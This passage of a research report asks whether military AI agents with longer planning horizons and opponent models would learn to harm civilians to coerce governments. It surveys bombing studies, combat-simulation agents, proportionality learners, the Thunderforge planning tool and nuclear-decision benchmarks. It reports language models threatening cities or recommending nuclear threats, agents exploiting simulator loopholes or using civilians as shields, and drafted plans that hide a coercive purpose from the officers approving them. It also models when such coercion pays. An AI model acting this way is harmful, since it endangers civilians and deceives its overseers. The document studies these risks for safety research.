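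Kocher and colleagues explain the result through the villagers' incentives. If soldiers punish only people who help insurgents, a villager can protect herself by refusing to help. Bombs fall on everyone in the area, so refusing does not protect her, and joining the insurgents may even make her safer. Most villagers also could not drive the Viet Cong away by themselves.

It is hard to say how much of this bombing was coercive. In some areas, leaflets warned villagers that the planes would return and urged them to leave before it was too late. One general told a journalist that blasting villages would drive people into refugee camps and leave the guerrillas without support. That would be brute force rather than coercion. But the researchers found no direct evidence that terrorising civilians was official policy across South Vietnam, and the rules required approval for air strikes and often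 a warning. The bombing itself may have affected the villagers' later behaviour more than the purpose behind it did.

### A targeting algorithm with a feedback loop

Aircraft might have bombed hamlets that were already about to fall to the insurgents. Kocher and colleagues tried to rule this out by using control in July and August to predict bombing in September, while holding September's control constant. They also matched bombed hamlets with similar unbombed ones, and both methods produced the same result. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, object to the first method because insurgent strength in July could affect control in December other than through bombing.

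Dell and Querubin found a better comparison in the American targeting system. An algorithm combined answers to 169 questions into a security score between 1 and 5 for each hamlet, then rounded it to the nearest whole number. Planners saw only the rounded score, which was one of several factors they used to allocate air strikes. Two hamlets scoring 2.49 and 2.51 were almost equally secure, but their scores were rounded to 2 and 3. Hamlets just below a rounding threshold were more likely to be bombed than those just above it, even though which side they fell on was close to chance.

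Going from no bombing to the average amount made a village 27 percentage points more likely to have a Viet Cong guerrilla squad, when the average probability was 38 per cent. It made a Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians 9 points more likely, and made the local government 25 points less likely to collect taxes. Few people moved away, although some strategists had hoped that bombing would push villagers into cities, where the government could control them. Dell and Querubin also looked at a 1969 pilot, in which the military calculated the scores but did not distribute them. The thresholds made no difference in the pilot, which supports the conclusion that the bombing caused the effects.

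Bombing also made a hamlet less secure, so the algorithm gave it a lower security score the next time, and planners who relied on the scores were then more likely to bomb it again. The algorithm had no planning horizon and no model of how villagers would react. A longer horizon, or even a crude model of the villagers, might have prevented some of this harm.

### Shelling in Chechnya

*Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall, 2009) compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that it did not shell. Insurgent attacks in the shelled villages fell by 24 per cent relative to the others. Shelling that caused more deaths and destruction did not provoke more attacks.

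Lyall suggests two ways shelling could have this effect. It can drive people away and cut insurgents off from supplies, which would work without anyone making a concession. It can also turn villagers against the insurgents because they blame them for attracting the shells. In other wars, villagers have petitioned rebels to stop fighting nearby or formed militias against them. If Chechen villagers put similar pressure on insurgents, the shelling worked by coercion.

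Lyall's comparison depends on Russian gunners having chosen villages more or less at random. As Dell and Querubin summarise his case, soldiers were often drunk and fired at random intervals. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva questions whether this pattern of fire was truly random. Lyall addresses two other objections, that retaliation might have come later or in a different village.

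The disagreement with the Vietnam study may come partly from what the two studies measured. Kocher and colleagues point out that insurgents who fully control a village have little need to attack it, so fewer attacks could mean that the insurgents were losing or that they had won. The insurgents also differed. Chechen groups were small and local, so their neighbours may have found them easier to influence than the Viet Cong, whose party hierarchy could bring in help from elsewhere.

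The amount of violence could matter too. Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace* describes Yuri Zhukov's study of 35,130 incidents of government violence and 9,451 of rebel violence in Chechnya between 2000 and 2012. He found that moderate repression left a government worse off than either very little or a great deal, and found the same pattern in data from 71 other countries. A learner that started with little violence and changed its behaviour in small steps could learn restraint, because each increase would provoke more attacks. If it started beyond the worst point, it could learn to escalate, because each increase would seem to help.

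Researchers have not settled the question since. *The Bombing of Hospitals and Rebel Responses in Civil War* (2025), which examines government attacks on medical facilities in Syria, still calls the existing findings contradictory.

### Why failure may not prove that coercion fails

Groups that attack civilians may fail because they were weak to begin with. Suppose strong rebel groups win 60 per cent of their wars, while weak ones would win 10 per cent without terrorism. Only the weak groups use terrorism, and it raises their chance of winning to 15 per cent. Someone who compared only the resulting win rates, 15 per cent against 60, would conclude that terrorism makes groups much more likely to lose, although it improved the chances of the groups that used it.

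Downes found that states turn on civilians when a war is going badly, so this selection problem probably affects states as well. Fortna recognised that rebels don't choose terrorism at random, and examined where they use it before comparing outcomes. But researchers can only adjust for weaknesses that somebody has measured, and rebels may know about others.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Rebels might step up their attacks when they expect negotiations, to strengthen their position. Concessions would then follow terrorism even if the government had already decided to make them. Monthly data show the order of events more clearly, but not what each side expected.

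Studies of attacks will also tend to miss the cases in which coercion worked best, because when a government gives in to a threat before the shelling starts, there are no casualties to count. Horowitz and Reiter reduced this problem by including threats, but a threat made in private may leave no record.

The accidental experiment in Vietnam best addresses the selection problem, because the rounding of a score influenced which villages were bombed, and rounding has nothing to do with how desperate anyone is. The result suggests that bombing is a poor way to control villages. It is much weaker evidence on whether bombing a village can make a distant government give up a road, since the people who responded to the bombs were the villagers themselves. Nobody has found a similar accident that assigned threats against civilians to some governments and not to others.

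### How a longer horizon can make a mistake worse

If coercion through civilians usually fails, an agent that looks far ahead and models its adversary accurately will usually avoid it. In the original shelling example, the agent gives up 5 now for a better chance of a concession worth 100 after fifty steps. Suppose shelling actually raises that chance by only 2 percentage points. The expected gain is then 2 before discounting, which is less than the 5 given up, so an agent that knows this will spare the village at every discount factor.

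Now suppose the agent wrongly believes the original figure of 25 percentage points. If γ is 0.99, it will shell the village and gain almost nothing. An agent with a γ of 0.9 may hold the same false belief, but it is too short-sighted to act on it.

People often misjudge what violence against civilians will achieve. Cochran (2010) notes that much of the research on why belligerents target civilians concludes that they believe it will help them achieve their goals. In Vietnam, the national security adviser Walt Rostow wanted to show the peasants ruthlessly that the government would prevail, but Dell and Querubin's results suggest that bombing had the opposite effect. Kocher and colleagues argue that cause and effect are so hard to separate in these wars that it is unrealistic to expect commanders to predict what targeting civilians will do.

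An agent trained on human records would face the same difficulty. A language model's training data includes the confident memoirs of generals as well as the studies that contradict them, and scholars have also changed their minds. Abrahms (2012) describes how political scientists came to believe around the turn of the century that terrorism often wins major concessions, before several later studies argued that it doesn't work.

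An accurate model would protect civilians only where coercion fails. If Lyall is right about Chechnya, or Thomas about African governments, hurting civilians brings results in some wars, and in those wars a more accurate model would give an agent more reason to do it.

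## How far ahead do military learning agents look, and do they model the enemy's will?

An agent can learn that hurting villagers wins concessions only if its training includes villagers to hurt and an enemy who can concede. Military researchers have published details of several simulations they use to train agents, and these contain little besides soldiers, weapons and terrain. Language models that help plan campaigns differ because their training data includes text about civilians and frightened governments.

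### Agents in combat simulations

*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a planning aid under development at the US Military Academy at West Point. Its agent directs a squad of about ten soldiers against a similar enemy squad in a digital copy of a mock village where the US Army trains. The Naval Postgraduate School uses a simpler simulation called Atlatl, which resembles a board game with hexagonal spaces. In *Using Convolution Neural Networks to Develop Robust Combat Behaviors Through Reinforcement Learning*, Cannon and Goericke (2021) trained agents to command a few regiments in Atlatl. In *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, Black and Darken (2025) used it to train "managers" that decide where groups of three units should go, while fixed scripts control how the units move and fight.

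In *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent*, Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to command a battalion of up to ten companies. The team came from Airbus and the German armed forces.

| Agent | Length of one episode | What changes the reward | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corbett | Up to 5,000 steps | Enemies killed, soldiers lost, distance to the enemy, collisions | A squad of about ten soldiers |
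| Cannon and Goericke | 20 turns | Damage inflicted and suffered, control of cities, share of own force surviving | Mostly scripts, such as one that only shoots back |
| Black and Darken | 40 phases, 20 for each side | Damage inflicted and suffered, control of cities, own strength remaining | A script that attacks or defends depending on relative strength |
| Möbius and colleagues | One battle for a target area | Depends on the operator's objective, such as attacking quickly or losing few units | A player with its own companies, who defends the area if the agent attacks |

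These agents do not observe civilians, and the rewards described do not include them. The German agent writes its orders with a vocabulary of 22 words, digits and symbols. It can order units to attack, move or observe, and it can call in artillery or aircraft, but its vocabulary has no words for threatening or offering terms.

Corbett's agent has a γ of 0.99, which gives it an effective horizon of 100 steps, only 2 per cent of a full episode. Corbett describes a step as a movement of a fraction of a metre, so the agent mainly values what happens within its next hundred metres of walking. Black and Darken's managers have a lower γ, 0.93, but look much further ahead relative to the length of the game. Their effective horizon is about 14 decisions, and a manager makes a new decision only when all its surviving units have reached the last area it chose. Since each side has only 20 turns, this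 horizon probably covers most or all of the game, so the end of the episode limits a manager's foresight more than γ does.

Cannon and Goericke report that in earlier work by Boron, agents learned either to concentrate their forces or to use them sparingly, depending on the discount factor γ.

Corbett's results show that such agents can be far from planning a campaign. After almost four hours of training, the standard version of the agent earned an average reward of 7.75 per episode without killing any enemies. Corbett thinks it settled too early on a mediocre route. The reward may have encouraged this, because the squad could score well by approaching enemies without fighting them. Killing ten enemies would earn 9.5, while each decision that brought the squad closer to them earned 0.002, which adds up to 10 over 5,000 decisions.

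Corbett also tried a version labelled "shorter horizon", which earned slightly more reward and killed nobody either. The label refers to a training setting other than γ, which stayed at 0.99, so the comparison does not show what a more short-sighted agent would do.

Black and Darken had more success. Against the scripted opponent, their managers scored 490 on average, compared with about −1 for a second copy of the script and −603 for learning agents that controlled every unit individually. Learning worked best when confined to the larger decisions, which are also the ones a coercive strategy would involve.

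Some learning agents have been run outside simulators, though for much narrower tasks. *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles* (2024) describes running trained agents on a real uncrewed ground vehicle. The agent received a reward of 1 for each step in which the vehicle kept driving, 50 for reaching its goal, and −10 if time ran out.

### Why a longer horizon would not make these agents coerce

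An agent can learn to coerce an enemy by harming civilians in a simulation only if its actions can harm civilians, the enemy's decisions depend on that harm, and the agent's reward depends on those decisions. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.9999 would give casualties late in the battle more weight in the training of Corbett's squad, but the simulated houses would still contain no civilians.

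Adding civilians to a simulation would not be enough for an agent to learn coercive harm if the simulated enemy fought to the end regardless. In Atlatl, a unit whose strength falls below half drops out of the game as combat-ineffective. This crudely represents an enemy giving up, but only damage to the unit itself triggers it. Scoring also matters, because threats have no role against a competent opponent in a two-player zero-sum game.

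In one of Cannon and Goericke's scenarios, the scripted enemy unit retreats whenever two or more attacking units are next to it. Of five agents trained on this scenario, two came close to the best possible score. Achieving that score requires closing in with both units at once, driving the enemy back and eventually destroying it without loss. Two other agents settled on attacking in single file and did worse.

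The agents observed only the positions and strengths of the units and were given no explicit model of why the enemy retreats. Some still learned to exploit the script's consistent rule for retreating. The pressure was military, and the retreat itself earned no points. But if the script also made the enemy retreat when a village came under fire, and the agent could fire on the village, a similar learner might well learn to exploit that rule too.

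An agent can't learn to coerce an enemy by harming civilians in a simulation that has none, but it does learn to ignore them. In Black and Darken's game, a city is a grey hexagon. If there is only one, holding it earns 24 points per phase, so holding it for five phases earns more than eliminating a full-strength unit, which earns 100. In Cannon and Goericke's version, infantry in urban terrain take half the usual damage. Both rules can draw agents into towns, and the reward includes no penalty for fighting there.

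An agent that carried these habits into a real war would cause incidental harm. If it kept learning, it might also start to use the residents as shields.

Designers sometimes include civilians that the agent must avoid hitting. Sumability's brief summary, *AI Learns Naval Defense Tactics Through Trial and Error*, describes a wargame by the defence contractor Leidos and the software company Domino Data Lab. The agent had to defeat attacks on a fleet without harming nearby commercial ships. It could have used those ships for coercion only if the attackers cared what happened to the ships.

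### Simulating an enemy that can lose heart

Military modellers have good reason to include an enemy whose will can break, because real armies often stop fighting long before they are destroyed. Researchers at the American organisation RAND have worked on modelling the will to fight of both military units and whole nations. An agent can learn to frighten soldiers if a unit's will depends on its own losses, exhaustion and leadership, but if a nation's will depends on how much its civilians suffer, the agent can learn to shell villages to frighten the government.

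Suppose a simulated government starts with a will of 100 and surrenders when its will reaches 0, which earns the agent a reward of 100. Only shelling a village affects the government's will, and each step of shelling subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward. The table shows how patient the agent must be for shelling to be worthwhile.

| Effect of each step of shelling on the government's will | Steps until surrender | Threshold γ | Effective horizon |
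|---|---|---|---|
| No change, or an increase | Never | None | None |
| Falls by 2 | 50 | 0.915 | 12 steps |
| Falls by 4 | 25 | 0.811 | 5 steps |

The modeller has to choose the number in the first column, and doubling it from 2 to 4 cuts the horizon the agent needs by more than half. Research on real wars has not settled whether the number should be positive or negative. A modeller who relied on the studies of bombing in Vietnam would give agents a reason to spare villages, while one who relied on Lyall's study of Chechnya might build a simulation that rewards shelling.

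Models of public opinion raise the same problem. Villagers in these models could inform on fighters, join them or press them to leave, and each reaction gives the agent a different reason to protect or harm the villagers.

Finally, the agent must be rewarded when the enemy gives in. A designer might do this without having civilians in mind, by rewarding a signed settlement or an early end to the war. Möbius and colleagues let an operator tell their agent to attack as quickly as possible, which in their simulation means reaching the target area sooner. If a frightened government could order the defenders to leave, the same instruction might lead the agent to do whatever frightened the government fastest.

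Designers could also create such a path by accident. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) warns that learning agents sometimes exploit loopholes in a simulator. For example, if a programmer made enemy vehicles stop for refugees so that traffic looked realistic, an agent could learn to block roads with displaced people.

### Teaching an agent to judge proportionality

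Some researchers have made civilian harm the main subject of training. International law forbids attacks whose expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. In *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models*, Maathuis trained two kinds of learner to apply this rule. Each learner received one of 54 situations, defined by the severity of injuries, the severity of deaths, whether objects were damaged and the size of the military advantage. It then labelled the attack proportional or disproportional, with a reward of 10 for a correct answer and −10 for a wrong one.

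In a second version, the measure of injury also included psychological harm. This matters because coercion through civilians often depends on fear, which many counts of civilian harm leave out. Maathuis's *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (2026) makes the same comparison with a third learning method.

| Learner | Correct with physical harm only | Correct with psychological harm included |
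|---|---|---|
| SARSA, which learns a value for each answer in each situation | About 44% | About 41% |
| PPO, which adjusts the probability of each answer | 100% | 100% |

SARSA did worse than a program that always gave the more common answer, which would be right at least half the time. PPO got a perfect score, but it stored a separate answer for each of the 54 situations, and expert rules had already determined which answers were correct. The score shows that PPO could learn those rules, but not that it could judge an unfamiliar attack or estimate how many people would be hurt.

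The experiment also does not test how an agent would choose attacks. The learner received the same reward for correctly labelling a massacre as for correctly labelling a harmless strike, so the reward gave it no incentive to prevent harm. Maathuis set the discount factor γ at 0.9, but looking ahead brought no benefit because training drew situations at random and a label had no effect on what came next.

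The two learners also could not tell incidental harm from coercive harm, because an attack that terrifies a town by accident can have the same values on all four measures as one meant to terrify it. If a planner counted the hoped-for surrender as military advantage, the attack meant to terrify could even look more proportionate because it frightened people into giving in. Adding psychological harm to the calculation can protect civilians only if the estimate of military advantage excludes the benefits of frightening them.

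### Language models that plan campaigns

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, announced Thunderforge, a prototype project led by Scale AI with Anduril and Microsoft. According to Defense One (2025), the system would combine large language models with simulations and wargames between software agents, and help with "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment". The contract announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, describes agents that simulate wargames and refine proposed courses of action. Drinkall reports that Thunderforge is also meant to draft operations plans and orders.

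The combat agents lack both a long planning horizon and a model of the opponent. Thunderforge's advertised functions come much closer to what coercion requires, because a campaign plan looks weeks or months ahead and a wargame needs a simulated enemy that responds to the plan. The announcements do not specify how the simulated enemy decides when to give in, or whether civilian suffering affects that decision.

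There is less evidence of actual use. The first users were to be the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported in June that the Indo-Pacific command was about to use its Thunderforge work in an annual exercise against a simulated enemy. An official said this would be the command's first use of online AI tools in this way. In 2026, Corbett still described Thunderforge as supporting theatre-level planning, but did not say whether it had progressed beyond a prototype. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's research chief consolidated several innovation bodies in 2025, including the Defense Innovation Unit, the organisation behind Thunderforge.

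The Pentagon has also paid for similar work. Drinkall lists Defense Llama, a Meta model that Scale AI adapted to generate courses of action and analyse adversaries. He also lists contracts from June and July 2025 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for software agents that could help with planning and other military work. A contract shows what the Pentagon wanted to buy, which may differ from what its commanders now use.

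Drinkall lists Thunderforge as having human oversight built in. That could mean a commander approves every order, or only that staff choose between finished drafts. The difference matters for coercive harm because a draft may not reveal its purpose. An officer could approve a power cut because it would disable a radar, when the model had proposed it to pressure the population.

None of the military agents described here is known to have discovered coercion through civilians. For the combat agents, this reflects their simulations more than their abilities. For the planning tools, the public evidence is mostly announcements, contracts and plans for exercises, and classified tests could have produced results that outsiders haven't seen. The absence of a known case is therefore weak evidence that military agents don't learn to coerce.

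A planning model can also learn about coercion without a simulator. In Payne's nuclear games, danger to cities had no effect on the score, but the models still threatened cities. A wargame might not correct this tendency if the same language model wrote the plan and played the enemy. A model that had learned from memoirs and histories that bombing breaks a nation's will could recommend bombing, then play a government that surrendered when bombed. The planners would see a successful test, although the test had only repeated the assumption behind the plan.

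## Does better planning shift harm from incidental to coercive?

Military agents will probably get better at seeing the battlefield, planning ahead and predicting what an enemy will do. Better sight could spare many civilians whom armies now harm by accident, while better planning and prediction could make it easier to coerce a government by harming its civilians. If both happen, coercive harm will make up a larger share of all harm to civilians, though the total may not rise.

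### When the share rises and the total falls

The table compares four agents fighting the same war. The numbers are invented, and they leave out instrumental harm that isn't coercive.

| Agent | Incidental deaths | Coercive deaths | Total | Coercive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Sees better | 30 | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| Sees better and coerces more | 30 | 20 | 50 | 40% |
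| Coerces more but sees no better | 90 | 60 | 150 | 40% |

The second agent's coercive share is more than double the original's, although it does no more coercive harm and kills 60 fewer people. The last two agents have the same share, but one kills three times as many people as the other. Reporting only the share could make a fall in incidental harm look like a rise in coercion.

An agent that threatened twenty villages and won a concession each time without killing anyone would have a coercive share of zero in this table. A fair comparison would count threats, and the fear and flight they cause, separately from deaths.

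### Which accidents could better perception prevent?

CNA, an American research organisation, has studied about 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, used this work to ask what harm AI could prevent. The US military in Afghanistan had assumed that civilians died because they were close to a valid target. In about half the incidents, forces had instead mistaken civilians for the target, an error that a more precise weapon does not prevent. Early attempts to reduce the harm relied on the false assumption, and the number of incidents kept rising between 2006 and 2008.

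Lewis and Ilachinski suggest several narrow jobs for AI.

| How civilians came to harm | What an AI system could do |
|---|---|
| Forces tracking an enemy vehicle began following a civilian one by mistake | Warn that the vehicle is no longer the same one |
| People moved into the target area just before the strike | Watch the surroundings and raise an alert |
| Conditions changed after planners had estimated the likely casualties | Compare the latest images with the earlier ones |
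| Operators overlooked a red cross or another protected symbol | Recognise the symbol and alert the operator |

Lewis and Ilachinski apply these ideas to a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed ten civilians. The driver was an aid worker whom American forces mistook for a suicide bomber. His vehicle had reportedly stopped at his humanitarian organisation's premises that day. The military treated visits to suspicious places as evidence of a threat, but it had no equivalent process for noticing visits that suggested innocence. Lewis and Ilachinski think an alert about people entering the area, or a better record of ordinary civilian movements, might have helped.

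Some of these improvements would benefit even an agent that gave civilians no weight. Suppose firing a shell subtracts 1 from such an agent's reward and destroying an enemy vehicle adds 10. The agent will fire at any vehicle that has more than a 10 per cent chance of being hostile. A second agent that also loses 20 for hitting civilians will fire only when that chance exceeds 70 per cent. A better sensor helps both agents avoid wasting shells on civilian cars, so both hit fewer of them by mistake. But if the sensor shows a family standing beside a real target, only the second agent has a reason to wait.

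Perception is also only part of the problem. In *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations*, Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues (2024) identify four general failures behind CNA's cases. Somebody often knew a critical detail but didn't pass it on. Forces understood little about the civilians around them, acted on assumptions without evidence, and failed to consider safer options that were available. A good planner could search for those options, but it would prefer them only if civilian harm counted against a plan. Lewis and Ilachinski saw no sign that militaries were seeking new capabilities because they could protect civilians.

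A faster pace of war can increase harm to civilians even when strikes become more accurate. If an agent halves the proportion of its strikes that harm civilians but strikes three times as often, the number of harmful strikes rises by half.

CNA's analysis can't provide a baseline for the coercive share of harm, because Lewis and Ilachinski's categories cover only accidental or inadvertent harm. A detailed map of where civilians live and shelter could help an agent avoid shelling a crowded market, but it could also help an agent target one.

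### Knowing which governments will give in

A longer horizon makes slow coercion worthwhile, but it also adds slow plans that spare civilians, such as cutting off an army's fuel or negotiating a settlement. An accurate opponent model helps the agent choose among these plans, so it can either increase or reduce coercion.

Suppose an agent loses 5 points by shelling a village and gains 100 from a concession. One government in ten is easily frightened, and shelling raises the chance that it will concede by 40 percentage points. The other nine don't respond. An agent that can't tell the governments apart expects to gain 0.1 × 0.4 × 100 = 4 points from shelling, which is less than the 5 it would lose, so it never shells. An agent with an accurate model of each government shells in one dispute out of ten, where it expects to gain 40.

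If one government in five is easily frightened, an agent without an opponent model expects to gain 8 from shelling, so it shells in every dispute. An accurate model cuts the shelling by four-fifths, because the agent then shells only the villages of easily frightened governments.

Now suppose that shelling makes the four unafraid governments fight harder, so the agent loses an extra 5 each time. The agent without a model now expects to lose 1 on average and stops shelling, while the agent with the model still shells in one dispute out of five. Better knowledge of an adversary therefore tends to increase coercion when coercion leaves the agent worse off on average but occasionally works very well.

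### Are agents getting better at planning and at reading people?

The best-known measure of planning ability is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. In January, METR (2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 131 days since 2023. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, and one kind of error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

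The difficulty of multiplying an AI system's time horizon by a given factor also depends on the starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that took people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for the systems than tasks that took people two minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

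*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

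Companies' own data also show progress on real work, though from a lower base. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of tasks AI can handle in practice.

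None of these measures shows how far ahead an agent looks in a conflict. Writing a threat to a government might take a person ten minutes, though the concession could take months. A programming task may take a person a day, but the agent can run its code and see within seconds whether it works, and no opponent is trying to make it fail. Success on longer tasks suggests that agents can keep a complicated plan on course, but not that they can predict next year's retaliation or give it any weight.

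Evidence on opponent modelling is patchier, and much of it concerns older models. Researchers often test theory of mind with false-belief tasks, which ask what a misled character believes. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes forty such tasks, newly written so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. The same source reports that the older GPT-3.5 failed when a tester made a simple change to a standard story. In the usual version, a character finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. When the tester made the bag transparent, the character could see the popcorn, but the model did not recognise that the character's belief had changed.

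*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stronger models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, scored slightly above chance on harder stories about who believes what, which ExploreToM found by automatic search.

The failure most relevant to coercion occurs when a model correctly infers what a person thinks or feels but doesn't use that inference to choose an action. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) says that models such as GPT-4 score almost perfectly on basic tests of this ability but frequently fail to apply their inferences when making decisions. In ToM-SSI, a 2025 test that places models in social situations, they often did worse than humans when interests were mixed. A planning agent with this weakness might correctly write that ministers fear a collapse in morale, then choose a plan that ignores that fear.

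*A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) finds that most authors reach sceptical conclusions about theory of mind in language models. The evidence that models can complete longer tasks is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that they have become better at modelling opponents. Theory-of-mind tests about mislabelled bags also don't show whether a model could judge how much suffering a government would tolerate.

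### Do more capable models threaten more?

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison. The team works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, and at Scale AI, the company leading Thunderforge. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, including 76 about escalation in which a model advised a nuclear-armed state to choose one of five options: avoid escalation, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear weapons, or use nuclear weapons. Eight models answered every version of every scenario five times, giving about 380,000 responses across the benchmark.

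In the escalation scenarios, models recommended a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 per cent of responses, depending on the model, but nuclear use in less than 2 per cent. In one example, China had destroyed half of America's nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes. Gemini recommended threatening nuclear retaliation because this might make China stop without starting a nuclear war. This reasoning is coercive, but the option didn't specify what the missiles would hit, and there was no mention of civilians in Gemini's explanation. The benchmark does not distinguish threats against cities from threats against armies.

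The results don't show that better planners threaten more. GLM and DeepSeek chose nuclear options most often, and they were also the least consistent when Jensen and colleagues repeated the same question. In 78 per cent of the cases where DeepSeek chose a nuclear option, it chose a non-nuclear option for the same question in at least one other run. Many of its threats may therefore reflect unstable answers rather than a considered plan. But Gemini, the most consistent model, recommended both nuclear use and no escalation more often than any other model did, with no escalation making up 58 per cent of its responses.

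Averaged over the eight models, the combined rate of nuclear threats and nuclear use was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. This gap might reflect real differences in strategy, or stories the models had learned about each country. In either case, the rate tripled without any change in the models' planning ability.

Jensen and colleagues tested only one version from each model family, so their results can't show whether threats become more common from one generation to the next. Each question also allowed only one decision, so the models never saw how the adversary reacted. The conflict simulations provide only weak evidence. In Payne's nuclear games, the model that forecast best also threatened cities most, but in Drinkall's air war, the newest of the three models struck civilians least.

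Running several generations of one model through the same scenario would be better, but it would still mix two changes, because a newer model is usually more capable and has usually had different safety training. Suppose nuclear threats fall from 20 per cent of responses to 15 per cent between two versions. Greater capability might have added 5 percentage points while new safety training removed 10. If an army then retrained the model and weakened its safeguards, the newer version could be the more coercive one.

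Jensen and colleagues can't separate these causes, because developers don't disclose how they train their models. A developer could separate them by testing each generation of its models before and after safety training. Outsiders could vary how much reasoning a single model is allowed to do before it answers, which changes its planning but not its training.

### Arguments for and against a shift

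Better planning could raise the coercive share of civilian harm, partly by reducing accidents. Armies have reasons to avoid misidentifying targets even if they care little about civilians, and each accident they prevent makes coercion a larger share of the remaining harm. Long horizons have also helped learning agents extort opponents in repeated games. Hurting civilians usually fails as coercion in human wars, but an agent that could recognise the exceptions would have a reason to coerce that a less discerning agent lacks.

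A penalty for civilian deaths could also raise the coercive share of harm. It discourages careless shelling, which incurs the penalty whenever it kills civilians, but an agent whose threats usually succeed will rarely have to carry them out and so will rarely be penalized.

However, a better planner has less need to coerce. It may be able to defeat the enemy's army or find terms that both sides accept, and Downes found that states tend to target civilians when a war is going badly. An agent that overestimates what terror achieves, as many commanders have, would also coerce less once it had an accurate model. Some coercion already occurs without better planning, since short-sighted agents can learn to use civilians as shields and language models make threats that rarely work. Better planning might replace some of those threats with something more effective and less cruel.

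Incidental harm might not fall much either, if nobody gives civilians any weight or if automation makes attacks more frequent. The coercive share of harm could then stay low while total harm rose.

Better planning seems more likely to raise the coercive share of harm than the amount of coercion. The share rises whenever incidental harm falls faster than coercive harm, but for the amount of coercion to rise, agents must find enough situations in which it is their best option.

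### An experiment to separate horizon from opponent modelling

Researchers could test these arguments by training agents in a single simulated war. The simulation would need an enemy army, a government able to make concessions, and villages that the agent could harm. The agent should also be able to win by fighting the army or by negotiating, since coercion will look too attractive if nothing else works.

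The experiment would compare four kinds of agent, combining a short or long horizon with the presence or absence of an opponent model. If the government takes fifty steps to respond, discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99 would make a clear contrast. Half the agents would receive forecasts of how the government would react to each action. The others would get no forecasts and no memory of earlier disputes, because a network with memory might learn its own model of the government. All the agents would have the same reward, sensors and amount of training.

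A long-horizon agent might fail to coerce only because it hadn't learned to pursue delayed rewards. The simulation should therefore include another delayed reward, such as one for besieging a fort that holds only soldiers. If the agent never learned to besiege the fort, its failure to coerce would be weak evidence about whether better planning leads to coercion.

To classify the harm, researchers could save the simulation just before each attack on a village and replay it many times in each of three versions. In the first, nothing is changed. In the second, the shells fall but leave the villagers unhurt. In the third, the villagers are harmed but nobody who makes decisions for the enemy finds out.

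| Agent's average reward compared with the normal version | Type of harm |
|---|---|
| Unchanged when the villagers are unhurt | Incidental |
| Falls when they are unhurt, but not when the enemy doesn't find out | Instrumental but not coercive |
| Falls in both cases | Coercive |

To find out whether the concessions had taught the agents to shell villages, researchers would also have to train a second group of agents in a world where the government never hears about the shelling. They should report both the amount and the share of each type of harm, and count threats that the agents never had to carry out.

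The most informative comparison would be between long-horizon agents with and without an opponent model. If coercion needs both foresight and an opponent model, only the agents with a model should coerce when concessions are slow. If foresight is enough, the agents without a model should learn to coerce too. If accurate models mainly discourage coercion, adding one should reduce the shelling of villages. The short-horizon agents would be useful in a second version where the government reacts within two steps, since even they might learn to coerce there.

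The simulation would also need several versions of the government, some that give in under pressure and some that fight harder. As the earlier arithmetic shows, the same opponent model could increase or reduce coercion depending on how many governments of each kind the agent met. A simulation could measure how strongly planning horizon and opponent modelling affect coercion for any given mixture of governments, but it could not show which mixture a real army would face.

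## Would limiting horizon or opponent modelling prevent coercive harm?

Shortening an agent's planning horizon or preventing it from modelling its opponent would block some coercion, especially where concessions come slowly. But neither limit gives the agent a reason to spare civilians, so it would still harm them incidentally, and a short horizon can make some of that harm worse.

### Low discount factors and short episodes

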